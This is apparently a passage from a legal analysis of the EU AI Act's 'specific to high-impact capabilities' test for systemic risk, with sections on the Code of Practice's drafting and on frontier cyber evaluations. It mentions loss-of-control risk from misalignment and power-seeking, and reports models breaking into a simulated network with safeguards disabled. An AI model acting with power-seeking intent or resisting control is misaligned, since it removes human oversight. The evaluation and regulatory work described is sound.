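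Another complaint is that the definition leaves out some serious risks. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a risk does not count as systemic, however high it is, if it is roughly the same in advanced and less advanced models. A provider could then know that its model causes serious harm and still have no duty under Article 55 to address it. This is a good reason to dislike the definition, but a weaker reason to think it means something else.

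### The case for the presence reading

"Specific to" also has a looser sense. A surveyor may list the risks specific to a house, such as damp and subsidence, without suggesting that no other house has them. In this sense, a risk is specific to a capability if it comes from that capability, regardless of who else has the capability.

The best textual argument for the presence reading comes from the word "match" in Article 3(64). Suppose we assess each ability separately. If the old chatbot writes fluent text as well as the most advanced models do, its ability matches one "recorded in the most advanced" models and is therefore, literally, a high-impact capability. Any risk that comes from fluent text then comes from a high-impact capability, in the old model as well as the new one. Hacker and colleagues give text production and image generation as examples of such shared capabilities, and note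 that this reading could make hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and large-scale discrimination count as systemic risks.

The presence reading also fits a common view of responsibility. A company whose factory pollutes a river usually cannot excuse itself by pointing to an older factory upstream that pollutes just as much.

Hacker and colleagues nevertheless reject it, mainly because Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute. This makes sense only if the capabilities are advanced, since a threshold of 10^25 operations isn't needed to identify a basic capability such as producing text.

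The argument from "match" has a similar weakness. Almost every general-purpose model matches the most advanced models at some easy task, so almost every model would have high-impact capabilities and belong in the heavier tier. A defender of the presence reading could classify models by their overall capability and identify risks by their individual abilities, which the Act does not rule out. But the presence reading also requires an ability to count as high-impact even when every model on the market has it, and then the comparison with "the most advanced" models has no effect.

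The word "specific" also adds little, because nearly every harm from a model's output comes from something the model can do. The requirement would still exclude a few things, such as the environmental impact of training and the theft of customer data from the provider's servers, but that is very little for the first condition in the definition to exclude.

### A conclusion the authors do not like

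Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition. They consider it a conceptual error to tie systemic risk to advanced capabilities at all, because less advanced models can also do serious damage that spreads widely. They mention image models well behind the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures, and ageing AI in banks that keeps failing. (Legislators have since tackled the fake nudes by a different route. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds a prohibition on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the prohibition does not depend on how advanced the underlying model is.)

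They propose separating two questions that Article 3(65) combines. The law would first define systemic risk by the harm and its spread, for models of any capability. It would then state which providers have duties, using thresholds such as training compute, benchmark results, release date or company size. Such limits can be justified for several reasons, including sparing small companies, giving everyone a clear cutoff and concentrating enforcement where it is most useful. The law would then exempt the provider of a weaker model as an explicit policy choice, without implying that its model could not pose a systemic risk.

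They conclude that the level reading prevails under the law as it stands. They would prefer a different result, which counts in favour of their analysis. Besides Article 51, they rely on the Code of Practice, which describes the relevant capabilities narrowly, and on the Commission's guidelines. These two arguments are weaker because neither document binds a court. All three arguments are against the presence reading, so they support the category reading just as well. The choice between the category and level readings depends on the definition of risk and on a recital.

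### The ordinary meaning, in four languages

*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), a study of another part of the Code, lists the usual methods of legal interpretation: the ordinary meaning of the words, their place in the surrounding law, and the purpose of the rule. It also mentions *effet utile*, the principle that one should read a provision so that it has a practical effect.

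In ordinary English, "specific to" usually suggests that something belongs only to one thing. That favours the category reading, or the level reading if "risk" means an amount. The Act uses "specific" more loosely elsewhere. Under Article 52(2), a provider may argue that its model presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics", and presumably those characteristics need not be unique to that model. This supports the presence reading only a little, because "specific characteristics" is a different construction from "specific to".

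All official language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so the English text has no special authority. The Court of Justice does not rely on one version alone, and where versions differ it looks at the law's purpose and general scheme. Ukrow reproduces the German text of Article 3, and the European Union (2024) published the Spanish and French texts in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

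| Language | Words for "specific to" | What has the impact on the market | What can spread along the value chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | "specific to" | Most naturally the risk | Most naturally the risk |
| German | "für … spezifisch" | The risk | The effects on the market |
| French | "spécifique aux" | Most naturally the risk | The risk |
| Spanish | "específico de" | The capabilities or the models | The risk |

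All four versions use a word from the same Latin root, so comparing them does not resolve the ambiguity. The German phrase can easily mean "characteristic of", and something characteristic of one thing can still occur elsewhere, as a rash is characteristic of measles but also occurs in other illnesses. The French and Spanish phrases are slightly closer to "peculiar to". These differences are slight, and it would be unwise to base a fine on them.

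The language versions differ more in the grammar around the phrase than in the phrase itself. In Spanish the verb for having an impact on the market is plural ("tienen"), so its subject cannot be the risk, which is singular. On a literal reading, the capabilities or models must affect the market, while the risk only has to be specific to those capabilities and able to spread. Separating important risks from trivial ones would then depend more on the specificity requirement, and a loose reading of that requirement would let in a great many risks.

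The Spanish plural is probably a mistake. Ukrow discusses a similar inconsistency in the German text, where Article 51 and Article 3(64) use different expressions for "high-impact capabilities". He considers this an editorial mistake because other versions, including the English and French, use the same expression in both places. Comparing language versions in this way also counts against the Spanish verb. Ukrow's commentary on Article 3(65) does not explain what "spezifisch" means.

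The language versions also differ on one word in the definition of high-impact capabilities. The English and French texts refer to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models. The German "festgestellt" is closer to "established", and the Spanish text refers to capabilities those models have *shown*. Showing a capability does not obviously require anyone to measure it. This weakens any argument that depends on the English word "recorded", including the argument that a capability nobody has tested for cannot raise the threshold for high-impact capabilities.

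### Recital 110 and the purpose of the rules

According to Recital 110 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. Hacker and colleagues cite the part about capabilities to support the level reading, since it suggests that systemic risk is a matter of degree.

That seems right, since a risk that grows with capability is easier to think of as an amount than as a type that is either present or absent. But a defender of the category reading can answer that a new type of risk also grows with capability, starting from zero. The sentence even gives some support to the presence reading, because if *systemic* risks increase as models become more capable, a less capable model presumably already has some systemic risk. The sentence also lists reach alongside capabilities, but a risk that grows because more people use the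 model does not thereby become specific to what the model can do.

The recital's list of examples is stronger evidence against the category reading. It includes harmful bias, discrimination and disinformation, all of which models far from the frontier can produce. On the category reading, the legislators would have illustrated systemic risk with harms that do not qualify. The examples can fit the level reading, because a frontier model may make disinformation much more effective, but each one would have to pass that reading's test. They fit the presence reading most easily. A recital cannot override an article, so the list can only help to choose between meanings that the wording of Article 3(65) allows.

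The Act's purpose is hard to use in interpreting "specific to" because it supports both a broad and a narrow reading. According to the European Commission, the Act aims to promote innovation and the uptake of AI, which favours a narrow reading, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, which favours a broad one. The heavier tier has its own narrower purpose, but the Act does not state it. The rationale in the draft of November 2023, that such models are unpredictable, would cover new dangers and sharply increased ones, but not a long-familiar harm that has not grown.

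*Effet utile* is more helpful. Ukrow applies it to a neighbouring condition, that the effects must be able to spread along the value chain. He argues that the rules from Article 51 onwards would lose their practical effect if the Commission required strict proof of this, so it should presume that the effects can spread once the other conditions are met. He also insists that a broad reading must not contradict the wording. For "specific to", the same two considerations favour the middle option, the level reading, because the category reading leaves Article 55 with very little effect and the presence reading leaves the word "specific" with very little meaning. If Ukrow is right about the value chain, the specificity requirement also becomes more important, because the value-chain condition would exclude few risks.

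### What the Commission's guidelines support

The Commission has not chosen between the three readings, but two paragraphs of its July 2025 guidelines bear on the choice.

Paragraph 5, the introductory one, describes systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". On its face, this wording fits the category reading, since a risk that weaker models also pose is not specific to the most advanced ones. It is also compatible with the level reading if "risk" means an amount. It is incompatible with the presence reading, because if a risk comes from writing fluent text, and models of every quality write fluent text, the risk is not specific to the most advanced models in any ordinary sense. But this is weak evidence, since the paragraph is only a loose paraphrase.

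Paragraph 34 covers providers whose models exceed the compute threshold but who want to leave the heavier tier. If a provider shows that its model has no high-impact capabilities, the Commission will infer that the model presents no systemic risks, because those risks are "specific to high-impact capabilities". On this reading, a model can present systemic risk only if it has high-impact capabilities.

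This follows at once on the category reading. It also follows on the level reading, although the conclusion may sound strange. The weaker model may still pose a good deal of the risk, but it does not pose the larger amount that makes the risk specific to the frontier.

The presence reading has a problem whether or not abilities shared by all models count as high-impact. If they do not count, a model without high-impact capabilities can still have the shared ability that the risk comes from, so the Commission's inference fails. If they do count, the inference is valid but useless, because every general-purpose model has some of them and no provider could show that its model has none. The Commission plainly means providers to be able to use paragraph 34, so on this reading it must be assuming that shared abilities do not count. Hacker and colleagues also say that the guidelines assume high-impact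 capabilities exclude generic abilities, though the guidelines never state this outright.

Paragraph 34 thus counts against the presence reading but does not favor either of the other two. It explains why a model without high-impact capabilities has no systemic risk. Under Article 55, however, a provider whose model has such capabilities needs to know which of the model's many risks are specific to those capabilities, and the paragraph does not help with that.

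In its public questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission says that some general-purpose models could carry systemic risks if they are very capable or widely used, and gives the example of one model spreading harmful bias across many applications. This example is hard to reconcile with the category reading, since much weaker models are also biased. But the document is a short explanation for the public, and the example seems to depend more on wide use than on capability.

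The evidence favours the level reading, though not overwhelmingly. This reading fits the definition of risk, is compatible with recital 110 and paragraph 34, and leaves no part of the definition of systemic risk redundant. However, "specific to" does not naturally express a comparison of amounts, and a court that gave more weight to ordinary usage could reach a different result.

### Putting numbers on the readings

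Suppose a provider could estimate the expected harm from three risks by multiplying probability by severity. The figures are invented and show the expected harm, in millions of euros a year, for a weaker model and a frontier model.

| Risk | Weaker model | Frontier model | Ratio | Difference | Category reading | Level reading | Presence reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 10 | 90 | Excluded | Depends on the test | Included |
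| B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| C | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 200 | Excluded | Depends on the test | Included |

The category reading excludes all three risks because the weaker model already poses each of them. The presence reading includes all three, as long as each comes from a capability that the frontier model has. A risk that passes this test must still meet the conditions about the market and the value chain. Unlike the presence reading, the level reading excludes risk B because B has not increased, even though it is ten times as large as A in the frontier model.

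On the level reading, whether A and C qualify depends on how the increase is measured. Only A qualifies if the risk has to at least double, and only C qualifies if it has to rise by at least €100 million. Hacker and colleagues use the phrase "significantly higher", which is compatible with both tests. They also exclude risks that are "roughly" the same in both models, but it is unclear whether that covers C, where the increase is 20%.

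Even B is not simple, because probability and severity can be combined in ways other than multiplication. Suppose a weaker model has a 50% chance of causing a €2 million loss, and a frontier model has a 0.1% chance of causing a €1 billion loss. The expected loss is €1 million in both cases, so a test based on the product would show no increase, even though only the frontier model can cause a catastrophe. The wording of Article 3(2) allows treating these as different risks, and a sensible version of the level reading probably should do so.

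### The missing baseline

The comparison in the table needs a "weaker model", but neither the Act nor the guidelines identify one. This is a familiar difficulty with marginal risk, the *extra* risk that a technology adds to what people could already do without it. Marginal risk can't be measured until someone chooses a baseline, the situation to compare the new model with. Hacker and colleagues adopt the idea of marginal risk when they require a significant marginal increase in the most advanced models.

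Take risk A, with an expected harm of 100 from the frontier model, and suppose that it is fraud. Three possible baselines, again with invented figures, give very different results:

- A fraudster with a search engine and no AI causes an expected harm of 5, so the frontier model increases the risk 20 times.
- A fraudster with the old chatbot causes 10, so it increases the risk 10 times.
- A fraudster with the best model just below the frontier causes 90, so it increases the risk by about 11%.

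The Act's wording narrows the choice of baseline. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparing general-purpose models with each other, so the natural baseline is a general-purpose model that lacks them. Nothing in the Act's definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities supports using a person with no AI as the baseline, though that comparison is sensible for many policy questions.

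The wording also prevents a company from using its rivals' models as the baseline for the risk its own model adds. Article 3(65) refers to the capabilities "of general-purpose AI models", in the plural, so the risk has to be specific to that class of capabilities but need not be specific to one company's product. Rival frontier models have capabilities in the same class. If three companies have equally dangerous frontier models, none of them can therefore claim that its own adds no risk because criminals could use one of the other two.

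That still leaves every model below the frontier as a possible baseline. The obvious choice is the most capable of them, because if that model poses the same risk, the risk does not require high-impact capabilities. But with this baseline, almost no risk may count as specific to those capabilities. If eleven models are ranked by capability and each is about 26% more dangerous than the one before, the last is ten times as dangerous as the first, as in risk A, but no model is twice as dangerous as its neighbour. Under a rule that requires the risk to double, the top model's risk would count as specific when compared with the first model, but not when compared with the model just below it. When capabilities improve in small steps, the choice of baseline can therefore decide whether a risk counts as specific.

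A regulator could avoid both extremes by choosing a typical model clearly below the frontier as the baseline for risk and publishing its name. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave a similar choice to the regulator when they propose a reference model for the capability threshold. But their model marks the bottom of the group of most advanced models, so it couldn't also serve as the baseline for risk, which has to lie outside that group.

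Safeguards complicate the comparison further. A frontier model that refuses most harmful requests may cause less harm in practice than an older model that anyone can download and modify. If the comparison included safeguards, the frontier model's provider could conclude that it had no systemic risk to mitigate. The Commission rejects a similar argument in paragraph 40 of its guidelines, where it says that a model with mitigations stays in the heavier tier because it "still poses systemic risks". That paragraph concerns the classification of models, but its reasoning suggests that providers should compare the risks before safeguards are applied. Otherwise, a provider that succeeded in reducing a risk would no longer have a duty to keep reducing it.

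### How large an increase

Once the baseline is settled, someone still has to decide how much greater the risk must be. A ratio and a difference measure different things. In risk A, 90 of the 100 units of expected harm (90%) exist only because the frontier model is better than the weaker one. In risk C, the share is 200 of 1,200, or about 17%. If "specific" refers to how closely a risk depends on advanced capabilities, A is much more specific than C, and the ratio is the better test. But the difference is more than twice as large for C, and someone concerned with protecting the public would be unlikely to ignore that additional harm.

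Article 3(65) may offer a way to use both measures. The specificity requirement is about the link with capabilities, which a ratio captures reasonably well. The condition about a significant impact on the market is about size, for which an absolute amount is more suitable. A risk would then have to be much greater than in the baseline model *and* large enough to matter to the Union. A would pass the first test but might fail the second, while C would fail the first, so the second would not be needed. This reading is an inference from the structure of the definition, and neither the Commission nor Hacker and colleagues propose it.

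Another option is to treat only the increase as the risk. The extra €200 million in C exists only with high-impact capabilities, so it is entirely specific to them, and the remaining question is whether €200 million is significant for the Union market. This is the most literal reading of the definition of risk, and it means a large increase is not excluded merely because the old risk was large too. It is awkward in practice because a provider cannot design safeguards that stop only the additional fraud, so once the increase counts, the provider will in effect have to deal with the whole risk.

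All of these tests also rely on imprecise estimates. Nobody can estimate the expected harm from AI-assisted fraud to within 20%, let alone from a biological attack that has never happened. If the threshold were low enough to include C, most of the increases that met it would be errors in the estimates. A tenfold increase is easier to detect, but requiring one would exclude a risk that had grown from €1 billion to €5 billion.

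*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act leaves the uncertainty about general-purpose models unresolved and turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. The level reading is a fair example. It is probably the best interpretation of "specific to", but two providers applying it in good faith to the same model could choose different baselines and thresholds, and so list different systemic risks.

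## How the Code of Practice applies the requirement

The Code of Practice names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess, so providers have less room to differ in which risks they list. For all other risks, providers have to apply the specificity requirement themselves. The procedure is in the Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and seven other independent experts led the drafting of that chapter. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

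### Two routes onto the list

Measure 2.1 of the Code has two routes for identifying systemic risks, and a provider must follow both. One is an open search in three steps:

1. The provider compiles a list of risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It starts from the five broad types in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix adds examples that the provider must draw on, from major accidents to privacy, the environment and the concentration of power. The provider also takes into account past incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models.
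2. It analyses each candidate's nature, using Appendix 1.2, and its sources, using Appendix 1.3.
3. On that basis, it decides which candidates are systemic risks.

The other route involves no such analysis. Whatever the search turns up, the provider must include the four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials.
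- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

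In a September 2025 draft of their paper, Hacker and colleagues call these risks a "mandatory floor". This is more accurate than saying they need "particular attention", as the *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) does. That analysis is by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in drafting the Code. For each risk, the provider has to write scenarios of how the harm could occur, evaluate the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. A provider whose model is very poor at chemistry may well conclude that the chemical risk is acceptable, but only after doing this work.

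The Code in effect decides in advance that these four risks are specific to high-impact capabilities. It states that the characteristics in Appendix 1.2, which include specificity, were considered, but it does not explain how each risk meets the requirement. This choice is hard to reconcile with the category reading, which would probably exclude most of the four. Three of the four entries also describe the risk in terms of degree. The weapons and cyber entries mention "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" and significantly increasing the potential impact, and the manipulation entry mentions significantly enhanced capabilities for persuasion. This fits the level reading, but the baseline is still missing, because the Code does not specify whether the barriers must be lower than with a weaker model or than with no AI at all.

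### Essential and contributing characteristics

Specificity is an explicit test in the open search. Appendix 1.2.1 lists the three conditions in Article 3(65) as "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk. (In the Code, as in the German version of the Act, the impact rather than the risk must be able to spread along the value chain.) The entry on specificity repeats the words of the Act and cites Articles 3(64) and 3(65), but doesn't explain further what "specific to" means.

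Appendix 1.2.2 then lists six "contributing characteristics":

- The risk increases with the model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier.
- It increases with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- Its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A small number of actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

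The Code does not specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much weight each one has. The contrast with "essential" suggests that a risk can qualify as systemic without any of them, and that they are not enough on their own. A risk that grows with a model's reach must therefore still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

Growth with capability is an odd item to list as a contributing characteristic. Every specific risk increases with capability by definition on the level reading, and "emerges" at the frontier on the category reading. On either reading, every risk that passes the essential test has this characteristic, so it cannot help to distinguish one risk from another. It adds information only on the presence reading, where a risk can qualify even if it is just as great in a weaker model.

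This is an inference from the wording of the appendix, as Hacker and colleagues describe both lists without discussing the overlap. On its own, it gives the presence reading some support, because people do not usually list a characteristic that every candidate must already have.

There are two other explanations. One is that the drafters combined several texts without checking for overlaps. The essential characteristics come from Article 3(65), the first two contributing characteristics match recital 110, and the other four were already in the December 2024 draft. The other is that the two tests concern different comparisons. Specificity may be about today's frontier and the models below it, while capability-dependence may be about whether the risk will keep growing. In email fraud, for example, the risk from a model's writing alone could jump once and then level off, because flawless writing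 can't be improved. The first explanation seems more likely, and both are compatible with the level reading.

A recital of the Code supports that reading more directly. It says that, in cases of doubt, signatories should interpret Appendix 1 in light of "the probability and severity of harm" and the Act's definition of systemic risk. This encourages providers to think of risk as an amount. The support is limited, because probability and severity also matter for the separate condition about market impact, and the recital does not connect them to the word "specific".

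### Discriminatory bias, step by step

Suppose businesses use a frontier model to sort job applications, and the model tends to rank applicants from one ethnic group too low. Its provider, which has signed the Code, has to decide whether this is a systemic risk.

The provider can hardly leave discrimination off its list of candidates, because non-discrimination is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1. For the second step, the provider can start with Appendix 1.3, which lists "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk. The appendix classes it as a model propensity (a tendency to behave in a certain way) rather than a capability. Two other entries may also apply, one on capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" and one on the number of businesses and people using the model.

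The provider still has to analyse whether bias poses a systemic risk, because Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists it only as a *potential* source. The same list of propensities includes a "lack of performance reliability", which covers a great many ordinary faults, so inclusion alone does not make something a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues do conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, and they find some support for this in the Code's list.

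The essential characteristics are harder to establish, because the provider could argue that bias is a propensity and therefore cannot be specific to a capability. But the same argument would exclude much of the loss-of-control risk, which is one of the four mandatory risks. According to Appendix 1.4, that risk may come from misalignment and power-seeking behaviour, which are also propensities. The Code also defines a source as a factor that can cause systemic risk "alone or in combination with other factors". Bias could combine with a capability, such as the ability to process thousands of applications without supervision.

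Whether that is enough depends on the meaning of "specific to". On the category reading, discrimination does not meet the requirement, because much older models also discriminate. On the presence reading, it meets the requirement if the most advanced models have the relevant capability. On the level reading, the provider needs evidence that the frontier model makes discrimination significantly more likely or more harmful than a weaker model would.

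The third step is the provider's own decision, and the Code sets no baseline or threshold for it. If the provider decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it has to write scenarios and carry out evaluations, as it would for cyberattacks. If not, discrimination drops out of the procedure. The provider cannot drop cyber offence this way, even if its model is bad at hacking.

Hacker and colleagues doubt that this indirect route will lead providers and the AI Office to consider discrimination in practice. In their 2025 draft, they predicted that the Commission would probably focus first on the four specified risks and leave discrimination to the rules for companies that build or use high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software. The Commission had not announced such a policy.

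### How the list changed between drafts

Discrimination was on the mandatory list in the first two drafts.

| Version | Role of specificity | Risks every signatory must include | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No separate test, but Article 3(65) guides interpretation in cases of doubt | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Mandatory |
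| December 2024 | One of several "considerations" | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Mandatory |
| March 2025 | Condition for selecting further risks | The four in the final Code | On a list of other risks |
| July 2025 | "Essential characteristic" | The same four | Example to draw on when listing candidates |

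When the European Commission published the first draft of the Code, the drafters had not yet decided how to recognise a systemic risk and asked readers which criteria to use. They listed novelty among the attributes of systemic risks, with "precedented" and "unprecedented" as the two options, so they evidently did not think a systemic risk had to be new.

The next version, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), introduced specificity to high-impact capabilities and placed it first among the considerations behind its list of systemic risks. The draft encouraged signatories to use the same considerations when looking for further risks. Its entry on manipulation referred to risks "specific to high-impact capabilities", while its entry on discrimination referred to "risks from model propensities". The list also reflected practical criteria, such as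 whether major international frameworks recognise a risk and whether a provider can assess it. It therefore did not result from applying Article 3(65) alone, and a risk's absence from it does not prove that the risk fails the legal definition.

The AI Office suggested in a note added to this draft that parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines, because all providers, including those that do not sign the Code, need a uniform interpretation of "systemic risk". But the guidelines of July 2025 left the meaning of "specific to" open.

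In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, quotes the new rule. Providers had to consider these risks if they were reasonably foreseeable, but had to select them for further assessment only if they were "specific to the high impact capabilities" of the models. The drafters justified the move by saying that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection law, were better suited to these risks. Article 3(65) contains no exception for risks that another law covers, although dividing the work between laws in this way may be sensible.

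The final version drops the separate list of optional risks and requires providers to start from all five broad types, so discrimination is more firmly included at the start of the procedure. However, the test for whether it remains included is much the same as in March, and calling specificity "essential" leaves little room to relax that test.

### The dispute over the mandatory list

Rights groups taking part in the process objected strongly to the March draft. CDT objected to a "two-stage approach", in which a model must first qualify for the more heavily regulated tier and each risk must then be tied to the model's high-impact capabilities. It argued that the Code should consider the scale of a model's impact, because the most capable models underlie many applications and so amplify old risks as well as creating new ones.

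This objection to the Code is only partly convincing, because the second stage comes from Article 3(65) and the drafters of a voluntary code could not remove it. CDT has a stronger argument that other laws do not fill the gap. It notes that the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model providers run neither. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to the company that builds the recruitment software, and that company usually cannot redesign the model inside it. CDT also argued that the drafters were wrong on the facts, because some discrimination does grow with a model's capabilities. In making this argument, CDT accepted the specificity requirement and tried to show that some discrimination meets it.

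According to the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), providers could refuse to give businesses that build on their models any information about optional risks the providers had not selected. External assessors would not catch the omission, because the March draft required them to examine only the risks that the provider had identified.

Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) went further in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, arguing that large-scale adoption alone can create a systemic risk. Caroli worked on the Act as a European Parliament staffer, and the article cites a letter from the Act's lead negotiators that makes the same point. These statements are evidence of what some negotiators intended, but they were made after the Act was adopted and cannot replace its wording.

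Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues also say that the legislators deliberately took recital 110 almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI. They see this as proof that bias and privacy belong among the systemic risks. But the borrowing can also support the opposite conclusion, because legislators who copied the examples may never have checked each one against the words "specific to". The examples would then be a less reliable guide to what that phrase means than if the legislators had written them for this definition.

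The people who argued for a narrow list are harder to identify. In their 2025 draft, Hacker and colleagues wrote that the large American technology companies and the "existential risk lobby" (groups concerned about AI causing human extinction) both wanted to emphasise AI safety and sideline current risks to fundamental rights. They cited no submission from either side, and their 2026 version describes the tension without naming the two groups. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues mention a participant at a March workshop who wanted fewer requirements so that Europe would not miss out on innovation, but the workshop's rules did not allow them to name the speaker.

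The 2025 draft also calls one argument for the narrow list valid, namely that bias and discrimination are "conventional" risks that machine-learning models have posed since the 2010s, so they are arguably not specific to the most advanced models. This argument applies the category reading, whereas the 2026 version adopts the level reading.

The drafters are the clearest source for a narrow approach. In a statement published with the final Code and reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs call specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition of systemic risk. They give this as the reason they expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have the heavier duties, but the number of providers depends on the definition of high-impact capabilities, not on the specificity requirement. The chairs also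 asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", which suggests that the Code had not settled the matter.

Hugging Face, a company that runs a large platform for sharing AI models, criticised the narrow list in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the March draft. It considered "loss of control", one of the listed risks, closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, and argued that smaller, open developers had no established scientific method for showing that they had dealt with it. This was the opposite of CDT's complaint that the list left out harms that were already happening.

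### Comparing a new model with an older one

The Code's one detailed method for comparing risk between models serves a different purpose. Under Appendix 2, a provider may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a particular systemic risk, which can reduce the provider's duties. For example, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the provider may not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model reports.

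The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have completed the Code's full assessment with an acceptable result. The provider must also know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think that its risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could occur.
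- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant short benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a small increase in capability if it does not materially increase the risk.
- No other known difference between the models is likely to increase the risk materially.

Suppose the reference model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking test. A new model that also solves 60% may qualify for cyber offence if the other conditions are met. One that solves 80% probably will not, unless the provider can show that the extra ability adds no material risk. That model might still qualify for chemical weapons, because the comparison is made separately for each risk. Samwald and colleagues also require a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

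This is close to what the level reading requires, since the provider compares the amount of a given risk in two models and assesses whether the increase is material. It shows that the drafters considered such comparisons workable. But it does not determine whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, because the provider makes the comparison only after identifying its systemic risks. The reference model is also the wrong baseline for that purpose, because it must be acceptably safe but can be one of the most advanced models, whereas the level reading requires a model that lacks high-impact capabilities.

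Another difference is that Appendix 2 compares individual versions of models and takes their safety measures into account. For risk assessment in general, the Code's glossary includes versions with few or no safeguards, which supports measuring a risk before safeguards when deciding whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider that used the Appendix 2 method for that decision would therefore have to choose a weaker reference model and compare the two models without their safeguards.

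## Testing the link on particular risks

The level reading requires measuring the same risk in a frontier model and a weaker one, both without safeguards. Researchers have come close to this for cyberattacks. For most other harms, they have compared people who use AI with people who do not, or counted one kind of mistake in a series of models, so a provider has to infer what these studies did not measure.

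### Cyber offence

The strongest evidence comes from a test that an older model always failed and two newer ones always passed. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models worked without human help, and the institute, a government research body, had planted no weakness for them to find. It spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, who also gives these figures:

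| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the attacker. The AI Security Institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and it notes in its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results therefore do not describe the publicly available versions. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the simulation also had no security team watching for intruders, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

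This makes the test a poor guide to how often an attack on a real company would succeed, but it weakens the comparison between models much less. The level reading requires testing without safeguards. The lack of defenders presumably helped all three models, and so did the setup error, if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start.

GPT-5.6 Sol is also a demanding baseline. OpenAI had rated its cyber capabilities "High" rather than "Critical". The "Critical" rating is for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. GPT-5.6 Sol may well count as one of the most advanced models itself, in which case the proper baseline is a weaker model. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero, and a weaker model would be unlikely to do better, so the conclusion is the same.

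A pass-or-fail test exaggerates differences, because a model that nearly breaks in scores the same as one that makes no progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, measures skill more gradually, with 226 challenges of varying difficulty that use real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). If the number solved is a fair stand-in for risk, the risk grew by a factor of 2.5. That would satisfy a rule that requires risk to double, but not one that requires it to grow tenfold.

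A success rate can also hide an increase. Both Astra models broke into the network every time. But at the median costs in the table, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 23 attacks with GPT-6 Astra and 59 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Not every new model brings such a jump. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5 is much better than Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack), but only modestly better than Claude Mythos Preview. The increase over Opus 4.8 would probably count as significant but the increase over Mythos Preview might not, so the choice of baseline can decide the outcome for real models as well as hypothetical ones.

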